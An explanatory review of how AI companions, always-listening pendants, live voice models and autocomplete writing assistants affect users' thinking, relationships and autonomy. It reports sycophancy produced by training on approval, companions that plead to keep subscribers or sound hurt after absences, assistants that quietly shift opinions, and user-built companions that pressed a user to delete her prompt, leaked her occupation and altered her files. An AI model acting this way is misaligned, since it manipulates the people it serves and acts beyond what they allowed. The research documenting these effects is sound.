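# Risks of real-time AI companions to thinking, relationships and autonomy

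## What real-time AI companions are and how they work

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build products solely for this purpose. Replika, released by Luka in 2017, gives each user one character that chats, remembers earlier conversations and can play a friend or romantic partner. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users create characters and talk to those made by others. But most people who use AI this way use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while 8% had used Character.AI.

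The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines AI companions as chatbots designed to engage people emotionally. A definition based on how people use them fits the facts better because, as the report acknowledges, people also form relationships by accident with systems they opened to get work done.

A real-time AI companion responds continuously, or nearly so, to what a person types or says. It works only from those words and sounds. A lonely or worried person may value a companion because it answers at any hour, remembers what they have said and responds kindly. Researchers ask whether those same qualities can weaken people's thinking, displace their other relationships, or steer choices that people believe are their own.

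### From ELIZA to companion apps

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an account of the first famous conversational program, ELIZA, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply, so a remark about being unhappy came back as a question about being unhappy. It had no knowledge of the world and stored almost nothing of the conversation. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, nonetheless asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. This disturbed Weizenbaum, who became a prominent critic of giving computers roles like that of a therapist.

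Later systems removed ELIZA's limits one at a time. In 2014 Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China, a chatbot designed for long, emotionally engaging conversations. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, could then answer almost any remark on any subject, and ChatGPT made one available to the general public in late 2022. Chatbots later gained fluent speech and memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. The secretary's request shows that attachment can begin without these advances, but they give people much more to become attached to.

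### One message through the loop

Most companions run some version of the same loop. Suppose a user types to a companion called Mara, "My sister still hasn't called. Should I text her?"

The app sends this text to a server, which adds other text in front of it before any model processes it. The added text begins with the persona instructions, the developer's description of the character, which the user may never see. Mara's might describe her as warm, a little teasing and interested in the user's day. Users can often add to these instructions. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had given it a name.

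A language model retains nothing of a conversation once it finishes a reply, so the app has to keep its own notes and next add the relevant ones to the model's input. A common method converts each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar lists, and then picks the few notes whose lists are closest to that of the new message. Here the search might return two notes: that the user and her sister Anna quarrelled in March over their mother's house, and that the user regretted shouting.

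The model receives the persona, the two notes, the last few messages and the new question as one long document. It calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, selects one, adds it to the document and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Mara might answer that the user had regretted shouting, and that an apology could be a good way to begin. The two retrieved notes make Mara seem to the user like a friend who has been paying attention since March. If the search had instead brought up an old complaint that Anna always lets the user down, the same model might well have suggested waiting.

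Finally, the app saves the transcript, and it may also have a model write a new note for next time, such as "thinking of texting Anna, anxious about the silence". If the model wrongly notes that Anna refuses to speak to her, later replies will build on that mistake. The company's terms determine how else it can use the transcript, including whether it can train new models on it. Users seem to sense the uncertainty. In the same survey, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, while 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

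### Why training on approval favours agreement

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor companion, so developers train it further on people's judgements. In the standard method, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Some companies also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ordinary users give. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* such that

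P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose reply A assures the user that Anna is in the wrong, and reply B points out that the user did the shouting. If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. The developers then adjust the companion's model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. At the mathematical optimum of this procedure, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, so a mild preference among the raters becomes a nearly fixed tendency in the model.

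Real training stops short of that optimum, and developers mix in other signals, such as written rules and checks on factual accuracy. But training still pushes in that direction, and because raters judge a reply within moments of reading it, their scores don't reflect whether the sisters ever made up. As a result, models tend to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, which researchers call sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems often show it, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable.

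Some users notice this. In the American survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, yet 71% said it gives them good advice. Both groups may be right, since agreement is often deserved. But a user in the middle of a quarrel can't easily tell whether the chatbot's agreement is deserved.

### Degrees of continuity

Typed chat, one message at a time, is the least continuous form of AI companionship. The system normally receives only what the user decides to send, so she can pause to think and rewrite her question in private.

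Software that suggests words as a user types has to read the unfinished draft, including sentences the user would have deleted. It also shows its own wording before they have settled on theirs, which may affect what they think as well as how they write. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with a chatbot's help moved both people's own opinions and those expressed in their text towards the ones the model suggested.

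Live voice adds tone, pace, hesitation and background sound to what the system receives. It also lets the system interrupt the user mid-sentence or speak during a silence.

An always-on companion keeps listening or running when the user has not addressed it. One example is the Friend pendant, a microphone worn round the neck. Such a device can pick up the quarrel with Anna as it happens, whereas a chat app would get only the user's account afterwards. It also picks up Anna, who never agreed to take part.

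With proactive messages, the companion chooses when to start a conversation. It doesn't need to observe the user to do this. A timer and a stored note are enough for Mara to ask the user at nine in the evening how things went with Anna. The user may welcome the question, but it may also interrupt her while she is eating dinner or deciding for herself what to do. The company that sets the timer has a commercial interest in bringing her back to the app. Companions can combine these forms in different ways. A text-only companion can send proactive messages, and a very fluent voice system may stay silent until the user opens it.

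### Voice that listens while it speaks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of voice systems. The original ChatGPT Voice chained together three models, which transcribed the user's speech, wrote a reply and read it aloud. This was slow, and transcription could lose information such as tone. Its successor handled sound within a single model but still waited for the user to finish speaking, which it judged by listening for silence. If she said "I was thinking I might…" and stopped to think, the system could mistake the pause for the end of her turn and start talking.

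GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, and stay quiet if asked.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In every frame, the model reads the newest slice of the user's speech and emits one token, which is either a piece of a word or a timing signal. While the system is silent, it can only stay silent or start speaking. Once it is talking, it can continue, pause or yield. If the user stops for a second and a half in the middle of a thought, the model therefore has about 18 opportunities to interrupt. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* describes a similar system with longer slices,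 in which input and output alternate every 200 milliseconds.

In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had three openly available full-duplex models talk to one another in 7,560 one-minute conversations. How often a model cut into its partner's pauses depended mostly on which model was listening, which accounted for 74% of the variation. Taking over at the end of a turn depended mostly on the partner. Because no humans took part, the figures do not carry over directly to people, but they suggest that whether someone gets room to think depends largely on the model, and so developers can change it. Kim and colleagues also point out that speech can influence people in ways that text cannot, such as by interrupting them or using silence as pressure.

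A live conversation leaves records much as a typed one does. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI's server splits the stream of overlapping speech into separate messages, revises them as more sound arrives, and sends a final transcript to the company's analytics logs. When a long call exceeds the amount of text and sound the model can handle at once, the system prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened version of the conversation and switches to it without interrupting the audio. The system sends harder questions to a more capable model in the background while the voice continues the conversation.

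These abilities are already widely used. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, and it expects voice to become the main way people interact with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). In September, Google released its own live voice models, which *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) describes as built for natural conversation. Such models are also becoming easier to build. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing turn-based model in about 30 hours of computing on a single processor, whereas Moshi, an influential full-duplex model from 2024, was trained on 7 million hours of audio.

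In OpenAI's own comparisons, people rated five- to ten-minute conversations for pleasantness and flow, and strongly preferred GPT-Live to its predecessor. These ratings measure approval in the moment. The company also tested the model for emotional reliance before release and has begun longer-term monitoring, because a ten-minute conversation cannot show the effects of a year of use.

### Reliance, dependence, manipulation and autonomy

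Emotional reliance means regularly turning to the AI for comfort or support. It may not be harmful, for example, if a man talks about his day with a companion every evening but forgets about it when friends come to stay.

Emotional dependence is reliance that is hard to give up and that causes distress at separation or harms other parts of life. For example, a student is dependent if they have twice tried to stop, panic when the service goes down and miss lectures after nights of chatting. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. They assume 700 million weekly users, so this is about a million people. Signs of attachment in a transcript are weaker evidence than a diagnosis, so the number of dependent people could be well above or below that.

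Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. If a user hesitates to renew her subscription and the companion says it will die without her, it is exploiting her affection, whereas a list of prices and features would leave the decision to her judgement. A model can learn to make such pleas in training because they get users to renew, even if nobody planned it.

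Autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices that are their own. Bengio and colleagues divide it into authenticity (having values of one's own), agency (being able to act on them) and competence (having the understanding and self-control that both require). A user who hears Mara's case for texting Anna, weighs it against what she knows about her sister and decides to wait has exercised her autonomy, even though Mara supplied half the considerations. Friends influence each other in this way all the time. It is harder to say whether a sycophantic companion undermines autonomy. Each reason it gives may be true, but its training has favoured reasons that please the user. A person can reason carefully from a slanted selection and still reach a conclusion she would not have reached from a fairer one.

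### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as companion use. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found in May 2026 that 27% of American adult internet users, and more than a third of those under 50, had used AI for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. But those purposes included entertainment, by far the most common at 66% of the group. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI because they felt lonely, or about one adult internet user in twenty, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Attachment was more common, with 31% of the group considering their chatbot a friend and 24% saying they would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it.

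The figures for young people are similar. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of the AI varied widely by country, with almost half of the Australians with AI friends rating the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

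*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Counts of people who confide in a chatbot look very different from this count of messages, but both can be accurate if many people confide now and then while using the chatbot mostly for other things.

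### What surveys and trials can show

Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest. That gap combines any effect the AI had on its users with how much lonelier they would have been anyway. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may lead to both loneliness and AI use. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, and Gault quotes Gallup's own warning that its findings cannot settle whether the AI made people lonelier.

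A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance. In a large enough sample, the groups then start out alike on average, including in ways the researchers didn't think to measure. If a difference in loneliness later appears, the assigned condition is the likely cause. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely relative to the other (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Participants described asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from the chatbot.

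Random assignment does not remove every source of error. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, which may have influenced their answers about loneliness, and with a p-value of 0.03, the result could still be due to chance. Most participants were also not companion users, as 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. The trial is therefore good evidence that everyday use of assistants can displace human contact, but only indirect evidence about Mara.

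In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence on AI companions specifically to be mixed. Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence or social life. The results seem to vary with the user, the design and the pattern of use. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and noted research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more. Surveys cannot rule out this kind of reverse causation. The evidence on thinking is also thin, and most of it comes from work tools. In one study, clinicians' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In another, of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools rated their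 own critical thinking lower on a questionnaire, though this correlation is open to the same doubts as Gallup's.

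## Companions that listen all day and start conversations

Most people in these surveys and trials opened an app when they wanted to talk. The wearer of a Friend pendant doesn't have to open anything, because the pendant's microphone listens to everything nearby by default.

The Friend pendant has a microphone, a Bluetooth chip and an always-listening mode that uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to write replies and store "memories" (Fortune, 2025). The wearer holds down the pendant's light to speak to it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day*. The first version replied by text message to the wearer's phone, and could also text first about anything it had heard.

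Constant listening adds a difficult step to the start of the loop that produced Mara's reply. When a user types a question, the software receives her words, along with who she is and the fact that she wants an answer. A pendant picks up the sound of a room, so the software has to separate the voices, infer whether anyone is talking to it, and decide whether anything it heard calls for a message. A mistake in any of these tasks can produce an unwanted message.

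### Wearing the pendant

For *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about*, Roytburg (2025) wore a Friend for two weeks at work, on the subway and out with friends, and named it Amber. It often couldn't tell background talk from talk addressed to it. While she was chatting with a friend about the friend's job, Amber texted, "Sounds like quite the situation with this manager and VP!" During a meeting with her manager, it texted to ask what had earned her the manager's approval. It asked whether she was all right both when the room was quiet and when it was loud.

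Much of this happened because the pendant picked up speech poorly. Roytburg often had to press her lips to it and repeat herself two or three times, and replies usually took 7 to 10 seconds. After about a week and a half, Amber lost track of Roytburg's name. It also told her she was a "yellow" person, days after she had said her favourite colour was green. But it sometimes worked as advertised. It noticed that a comedian was good with the crowd, wished her luck as she hurried into a second meeting, and knew whom she meant by "that Irish guy", a man who had harassed her in a bar.

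Other reviewers had different experiences, partly because the software changed. Tom's Guide's reviewer found the pendant a "quiet comfort", though sometimes snarky and prone to misreading situations. Newser's *Wearable AI 'Friend' Gets Hostile* summarises a 2025 Wired review by Boone Ashworth, whose companion was sarcastic, argued with him and told him to take it or leave it. Schiffmann told Roytburg that he had modelled the personality on his own and then, after complaints, "lobotomized" it. These few reviews can show how the pendant behaves, but not whether it makes anyone less lonely.

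### The founder's case and the second version

Avi Schiffmann, Friend's founder, says the idea came from his own loneliness. According to Dezeen's *Friend AI necklace*, he was alone on a business trip to Tokyo with Tab, an earlier AI device he had built for productivity, and wanted more from it than conversation. By the time he opened orders for Friend in July 2024, he had given up on productivity. "Productivity is over, no one cares," he told Wired, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Friend is a $99 AI necklace that’s always listening*.

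He also argues that the constant microphone gives the pendant "context", because it was there when things happened. He gave Roytburg the example of a man whose girlfriend breaks up with him while he is wearing one. The man would pay any amount to ask a friend who had heard it all what he did wrong. Roytburg ended up testing this when someone broke up with her over the phone while she was wearing Amber. When she asked for advice, it had caught only "fragments" and asked her to explain. A better microphone might fix that, but unless the call was on speaker, it would still have heard only Roytburg's side, which is all an ordinary chatbot has to go on.

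Schiffmann told Roytburg in October 2025 that he had sold about 3,000 pendants, for a little under $400,000, and shipped 1,000 of them. He had spent $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, according to Fortune, and passers-by covered them with messages such as "Get real friends."

On July 30, 2026, he released a second version that answers aloud through a speaker. *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026) reports that the price rose from $129 to $249, and that the pendant keeps its memories of the wearer for only 30 days unless the wearer pays $9.99 a month. The first year with lasting memory costs about $369. A badly timed remark from the speaker is also harder to ignore than a text, because other people nearby can hear it.

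Buyers cannot adjust the new pendant's personality. *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) quotes the company's pledge that no friend will receive an update meant to "fundamentally change who they have become". This would rule out another "lobotomy", but ending the monthly payments could still change a friend. As with Mara, much of what makes a companion feel like a particular friend comes from its memories, and a wearer who stops paying loses all those older than a month, so people who have worn the pendant longer lose more by cancelling.

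The pledge also includes the questions "Are machines conscious? Are we? Will we ever know?" Wright reads this as a tacit claim that the pendants have a point of view. At least one owner seems to worry about hers. In a testimonial that Schiffmann posted, a woman has a seizure on camera, wakes in a hospital bed with cuts on her face, and recalls hoping that Vector, her pendant, was okay.

### People who never agreed to take part

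Language Log's *Yay Newfriend in a pendant* quotes a Wired reporter who interviewed Schiffmann in San Francisco in 2024. California requires both parties to consent before anyone records a private conversation, and the reporter asked Schiffmann's permission before turning on a tape recorder. Schiffmann laughed and agreed. The reporter points out that the pendant round Schiffmann's neck had been listening to everyone in the room the whole time.

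Wearers consent to broad terms. Roytburg had to accept terms that send disputes to arbitration and let the company collect audio, video and voice data and use it to train AI. A student reviewer in The Dalhousie Gazette's *I tried the new Friend AI, so you don’t have to* (2026) agreed to constant recording and gave up the right to a jury trial. Schiffmann told Roytburg that the terms were deliberately "a bit extreme", that he had no plans to sell the data or train models on it, and that he was staying out of Europe to avoid regulatory trouble. He also said that owners can destroy their data by destroying the necklace, and the student destroyed theirs with a hammer.

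None of this covers the friend whose problems at work prompted Amber's text. She hadn't seen the terms and couldn't have known that a language model was commenting on her manager. Tom's Guide reports that the app says it deletes recordings after processing them, which protects her voice. But what she said about her manager can remain in the text message and in any memory the system stores, and that may be what she minds.

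Bystanders who notice the pendant often dislike it. Kylie Robison, Ashworth's co-reviewer, wore hers to an event full of AI enthusiasts, where people accused her of wearing a wire and asked whether it was legal. One Foot Tsunami's *With Friends Like These* (2025) quotes her calling it "an incredibly antisocial device to wear". But strangers asked other reviewers about it, and Tom's Guide's reviewer considered it a great conversation starter. Still, a wearer loses some companionship if her friends grow guarded around her.

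Amazon's Bee has a microphone that raises the same privacy problem as Friend's, but its software doesn't use the sound to act as a companion. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) describes Bee as a device that records everything it hears and turns it into notes, reminders and transcripts of the day's conversations, with a mute button for when the wearer wants privacy. Amazon bought the company in July 2025 and released two new models in October 2026, at $74.99 and $99.99, according to *ШІ гаджети, зроблені у вигляді прикрас, можуть надавати корисні послуги* (Сизов, 2026). Bee's transcripts may well preserve more of what a bystander said than Friend's memories do.

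### How the software decides to write first

Reviewers of Friend could see its texts but not the rules behind them. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines such rules in the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants built from the same kinds of parts, one system meant for both uses, and three add-on components. The researchers chose the twelve for contrast from 93 candidates and did not cover commercial products such as Friend. They did not run any of the projects, so their findings concern what the software permits and what its developers asked the model to do, which may differ from how it behaves.

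Many of these systems start conversations using a heartbeat, a timer that periodically runs the model when the user has sent nothing. Each time, the software gives the model the same kind of document it would for an ordinary reply, often including the time since the user's last message, but with a prompt to decide what to do now instead of a new message from the user. In a companion called pulse, the model's options are to explore, create something, contact the user or rest.

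The model's choices depend partly on what the system has stored about the user. GAIA, an assistant, instructs its model to treat only the user's own statements as evidence about her, so that the assistant's guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions, including the user's emotional triggers and how familiar the two have become. If a user types that her sister still hasn't called, GAIA might record that the user is waiting for a call, while Miru might record that the user is afraid of losing people, which she never said and which may not be true.

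Companions and assistants overlap in what they store about users. N.E.K.O, a companion, records the user's corrections, while Sentient, an assistant, stores facts about the user's health and relationships. Systems also handle deletion differently. Leon, an assistant, hides a deleted record at once but erases it only after a retention period. Ombre-Brain, a memory component for companions, archives memories as they fade, and its formula makes important, emotionally intense and frequently recalled ones fade more slowly. It could therefore archive a holiday the user wanted it to remember before it archives a bitter quarrel.

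### A silent afternoon

Suppose the user from the earlier example asks whether to text Anna at noon, closes the app and doesn't return until half past five.

If Mara ran on pulse with an hourly heartbeat, the timer would wake the model at one o'clock and the model might choose to rest. The software would still save an episode with a short note, such as "Quiet hour. Hoping she heard from Anna." At two o'clock the model would receive that note and the new time, and might write that it was still hoping. By half past five there would be five such notes. When the user came back, Mara could tell her it had been thinking about her all afternoon, although the model would have run only five times, probably for a few seconds each, and done nothing in between. Psycheros, another companion, has an optional mode that goes further by prompting the model to write first-person notes on the "texture" of passing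 time.

During the same five and a half hours, once the user had been idle for long enough, Sentient would merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions. It might find a note from March that she and Anna were not speaking, compare it with today's question, and mark the quarrel as ending. Its advice about Anna that evening would be different, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

Pulse and Sentient both run the model between conversations and save what it writes. Pulse writes the companion's story, which could make the user more attached to it, while Sentient edits its description of the user, which could change the advice she gets. Not all saved writing affects how a companion later behaves, however. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat writes entries about the times it decided not to message the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that shows those entries to the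 model again.

Some systems also treat silence as meaningful. Miru's developers tell its model that silence may signal restraint and that a long absence may signal coldness. While the app runs, variables representing Miru's mood and the user's mood change as the absence grows. But the user may have been away for an ordinary reason, such as a dentist appointment. If she returns to a companion that sounds hurt, she may start to feel that being away has bad consequences. Companion apps that plead with people who try to leave raise the same worry.

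### After the user says no

Assistants in this group need a practical reason to interrupt. GAIA acts on its own only for reminders and tasks that it is tracking, and Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth the user's attention. Companions can write because of the relationship alone. Miru, for example, may send a light greeting after a long silence. A message like "thinking of you" is harder to dismiss than a useless reminder, because it isn't meant to be useful and ignoring it can feel like a snub.

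These companions handle refusals in different ways. If a user declines one of N.E.K.O's invitations to play a game, the software waits longer before sending the next. Leon uses a model to check whether the user's reply was a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA's prompt instructs the model not to repeat the offer. Miru adds the user's reaction to its record of the relationship, which may continue to affect how the companion treats them. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows users this record.

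How firmly a refusal holds depends largely on whether code or a prompt enforces it. A limit in code works whatever the model writes. For example, Sentient's program holds back its notifications during quiet hours. The model usually follows a limit in a prompt, but occasional lapses can add up when a system wakes many times a day. If a companion wakes every hour and each time has an independent 99% chance of obeying an instruction to stay silent, the chance of a full week's silence is 0.99^168, or about 18%.

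A companion's default settings can also lead to unwanted messages. The dylan-heartbeat software normally pushes anything the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a special marker to stay silent. If the model wrote "I'll leave her in peace this afternoon" but left out the marker, the software would send her that sentence.

Code also has weaknesses. It can only cover situations the developer thought of, and in Leon's case the limit depends on a model's guess about whether "maybe later" means no. But a developer can test a rule in code and show it to others. A user can't tell from the conversation alone whether the companion stayed quiet all evening because a rule required it or because the model happened not to speak.

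### False beliefs and autonomy

A user who believes that a companion spent the afternoon thinking about her may act on that belief. In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that such beliefs reduce people's autonomy. She takes autonomy to be the ability to act according to one's values, which requires accurate beliefs about whatever is relevant to the decision. She proposes two tests of relevance.

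Under her intention test, a false belief undermines someone's autonomy if they needed the truth for their choice to match their intention. Someone who boards a train to Cambridge believing that it goes to Oxford has not done what they meant to do. If the train does stop at Oxford, their mistake about where it terminates doesn't matter. Under the materiality test, which she adapts from the law on informed consent to medical treatment, a false belief undermines autonomy if a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the truth into account. By both tests, the "hi mum" scam undermines autonomy. In this scam, a stranger texts a parent, claims to be their child with a lost phone and asks for money.

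Marchegiani's 2024 essay applies the tests to chatbots that people mistake for humans. She cites an experiment in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as experienced salespeople, but sales fell by about 80% when customers knew they were talking to a machine. Users of Friend or Mara already know this, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains how she has since extended the argument to them. She argues that talking to conversational AI is likely to undermine people's autonomy because it is likely to make them falsely believe that the AI has some humanlike attributes, and these beliefs undermine autonomy.

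The second premise holds for only some decisions. A user who asks Mara for a soup recipe can make the soup whether or not she thinks Mara cares about her. But if she cancels dinner with Anna so that Mara won't be lonely, and Mara can't be lonely, cancelling doesn't achieve her aim. Marchegiani also assumes, as she acknowledges, that missing relevant information reduces autonomy, which some philosophers dispute.

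### Builders who knew the mechanism

The first premise is about what people come to believe, so it matters what happens when they know exactly how a companion works. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. The researchers found the women through their public posts on one social media platform, so the sample includes only people keen enough to build or modify a companion and write about it. A sample like this can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are, and the researchers did not check the women's descriptions of their own systems.

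One participant had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. She was deeply moved when her companion searched the school's website after a wake-up she had scheduled for it. The researchers asked whether knowing that a program had triggered this changed her feelings. She said it didn't, because "waking him up was programmed" but what he did next was his own decision. Another participant said she knew AI has no consciousness, but hers felt more like a being with a soul when it had more autonomy.

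Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the code leaves a choice to the model. The first woman was right in a limited sense, because she had not told the model to look up the school, and it picked that detail from everything she had said. She went further by saying that the memory "mattered so much to him". Whether that belief is false depends on whether the model can care about anything, and it is unclear from the interviews how literally she meant it.

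The second woman is a harder case for Marchegiani's argument, because she rejected the belief but kept the feeling. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing a face in an object. People still see the face when they know it isn't there, and they may likewise keep responding to a program as a mind when they know what it is. If so, the first premise is too narrow, since companions may influence people through impressions they don't believe.

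Some philosophers are less worried because they think people treat chatbots as interactive fiction, so a user who cares about her companion's feelings is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that this view is illuminating but leaves the ethical concerns unresolved. The interviews support that conclusion because they describe companions doing things a film can't. One woman put a good deal of effort into connecting her companion to email so that it could write to pen pals, who were real people, and keep some letters private from her. Another deleted much of her system prompt at the "strong suggestion" of her companion, which had called the prompt too controlling. A third discovered that her companion had revealed her occupation in a forum post.

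But the builders could also correct and restrict their companions. The woman whose occupation appeared in the post had the post deleted and revised. Another made her companion's access read-only after it altered files on her computer, and a third required it to ask before it paid for a takeaway. The builders often added these controls after something had gone wrong, and some were only informal agreements with the model. Even so, the controls gave them considerable power over what their companions could do, however they felt about the companions.

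People who buy a finished companion have much less of that power, and the company that holds it may have different goals from theirs. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) notes that the pursuit of engagement and retention can reward companies for making chatbots more humanlike, while users and institutions bear the resulting harms. Feng and colleagues describe telling users that they are talking to an AI as a main focus of California's law on companion chatbots, but all ten builders already knew that about their companions. A buyer who gets a "thinking of you" message at nine in the evening could find it more useful to know that a timer prompted it, that the software sends messages by default, and that it recorded her last refusal as a sign of coldness.

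## Writing assistants that suggest words while a person is thinking

Software that completes a user's sentences interrupts her while she is still deciding what to say, and may do so many times in one paragraph, whereas a companion's "thinking of you" message interrupts whatever she happens to be doing. The software's influence is also easier to measure than a companion's, because researchers can give it a known slant, record every pause and keystroke, and then ask people what they believe.

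### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A random third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and suggested how their text might continue. For half of this group, the researchers set up the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

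People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their opinions moved too, which suggests that the slant of the posts was not only laziness by people paid to finish a short task. In a survey after the writing, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small by the usual convention, but the whole session took only about six minutes.

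Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported said that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those it contradicted, 30% said so, and only about 20% thought it had affected their argument. These breakdowns are less reliable than the main result because the researchers asked participants about their prior opinions only after they had written, and the assistant had slightly shifted what they recalled.

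### From a pause to a stated opinion

When the writer stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the 2023 assistant sent the text so far to a server, which added two instructions that the writer could not see. The first, at the top, was for GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The second repeated this just before the writer's latest sentence, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to follow the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter. The writer could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

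To study what writers are thinking at this point, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about the same question with a similar assistant and then talk through a replay of their session. One participant had planned to say that social media helps people with particular interests find each other. As they typed, the assistant suggested similar text, including the phrase "overall, social media is good for society". The participant deleted "overall", because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms, and kept the rest. They also added a personal experience to explain why they had said it, "because I kind of accepted this sentence that was generated for me". They did not think the assistant had influenced them, since they had turned down some of its suggestions.

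This writer already thought well of social media, so the assistant may not have changed their mind. But they started with a point about shared interests and ended with a judgment about all of society, and deleting "overall" did little to soften it. They then looked to their own life for reasons to support text the software had written.

Another participant meant to focus on the positives but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues argue that writers in this situation begin to judge whether they agree with each suggestion instead of working out what they think. Agreeing is much easier. A writer would agree with dozens of true statements about social media, and the assistant determines which of them the writer sees.

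Some participants resisted the suggestions. One, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible so that they wouldn't have time to appear. Another, who disliked social media but had an assistant that suggested favourable views of it, rebutted the suggestions but still ended up writing about the topics they raised.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a person's post mentioned a topic were about 4 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high counting only the words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and also shows an effect in the same direction. People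 with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, while those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world.

### Warnings that made no difference

Several of the same researchers have since repeated the test with newer models and more topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments involving 2,582 people, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

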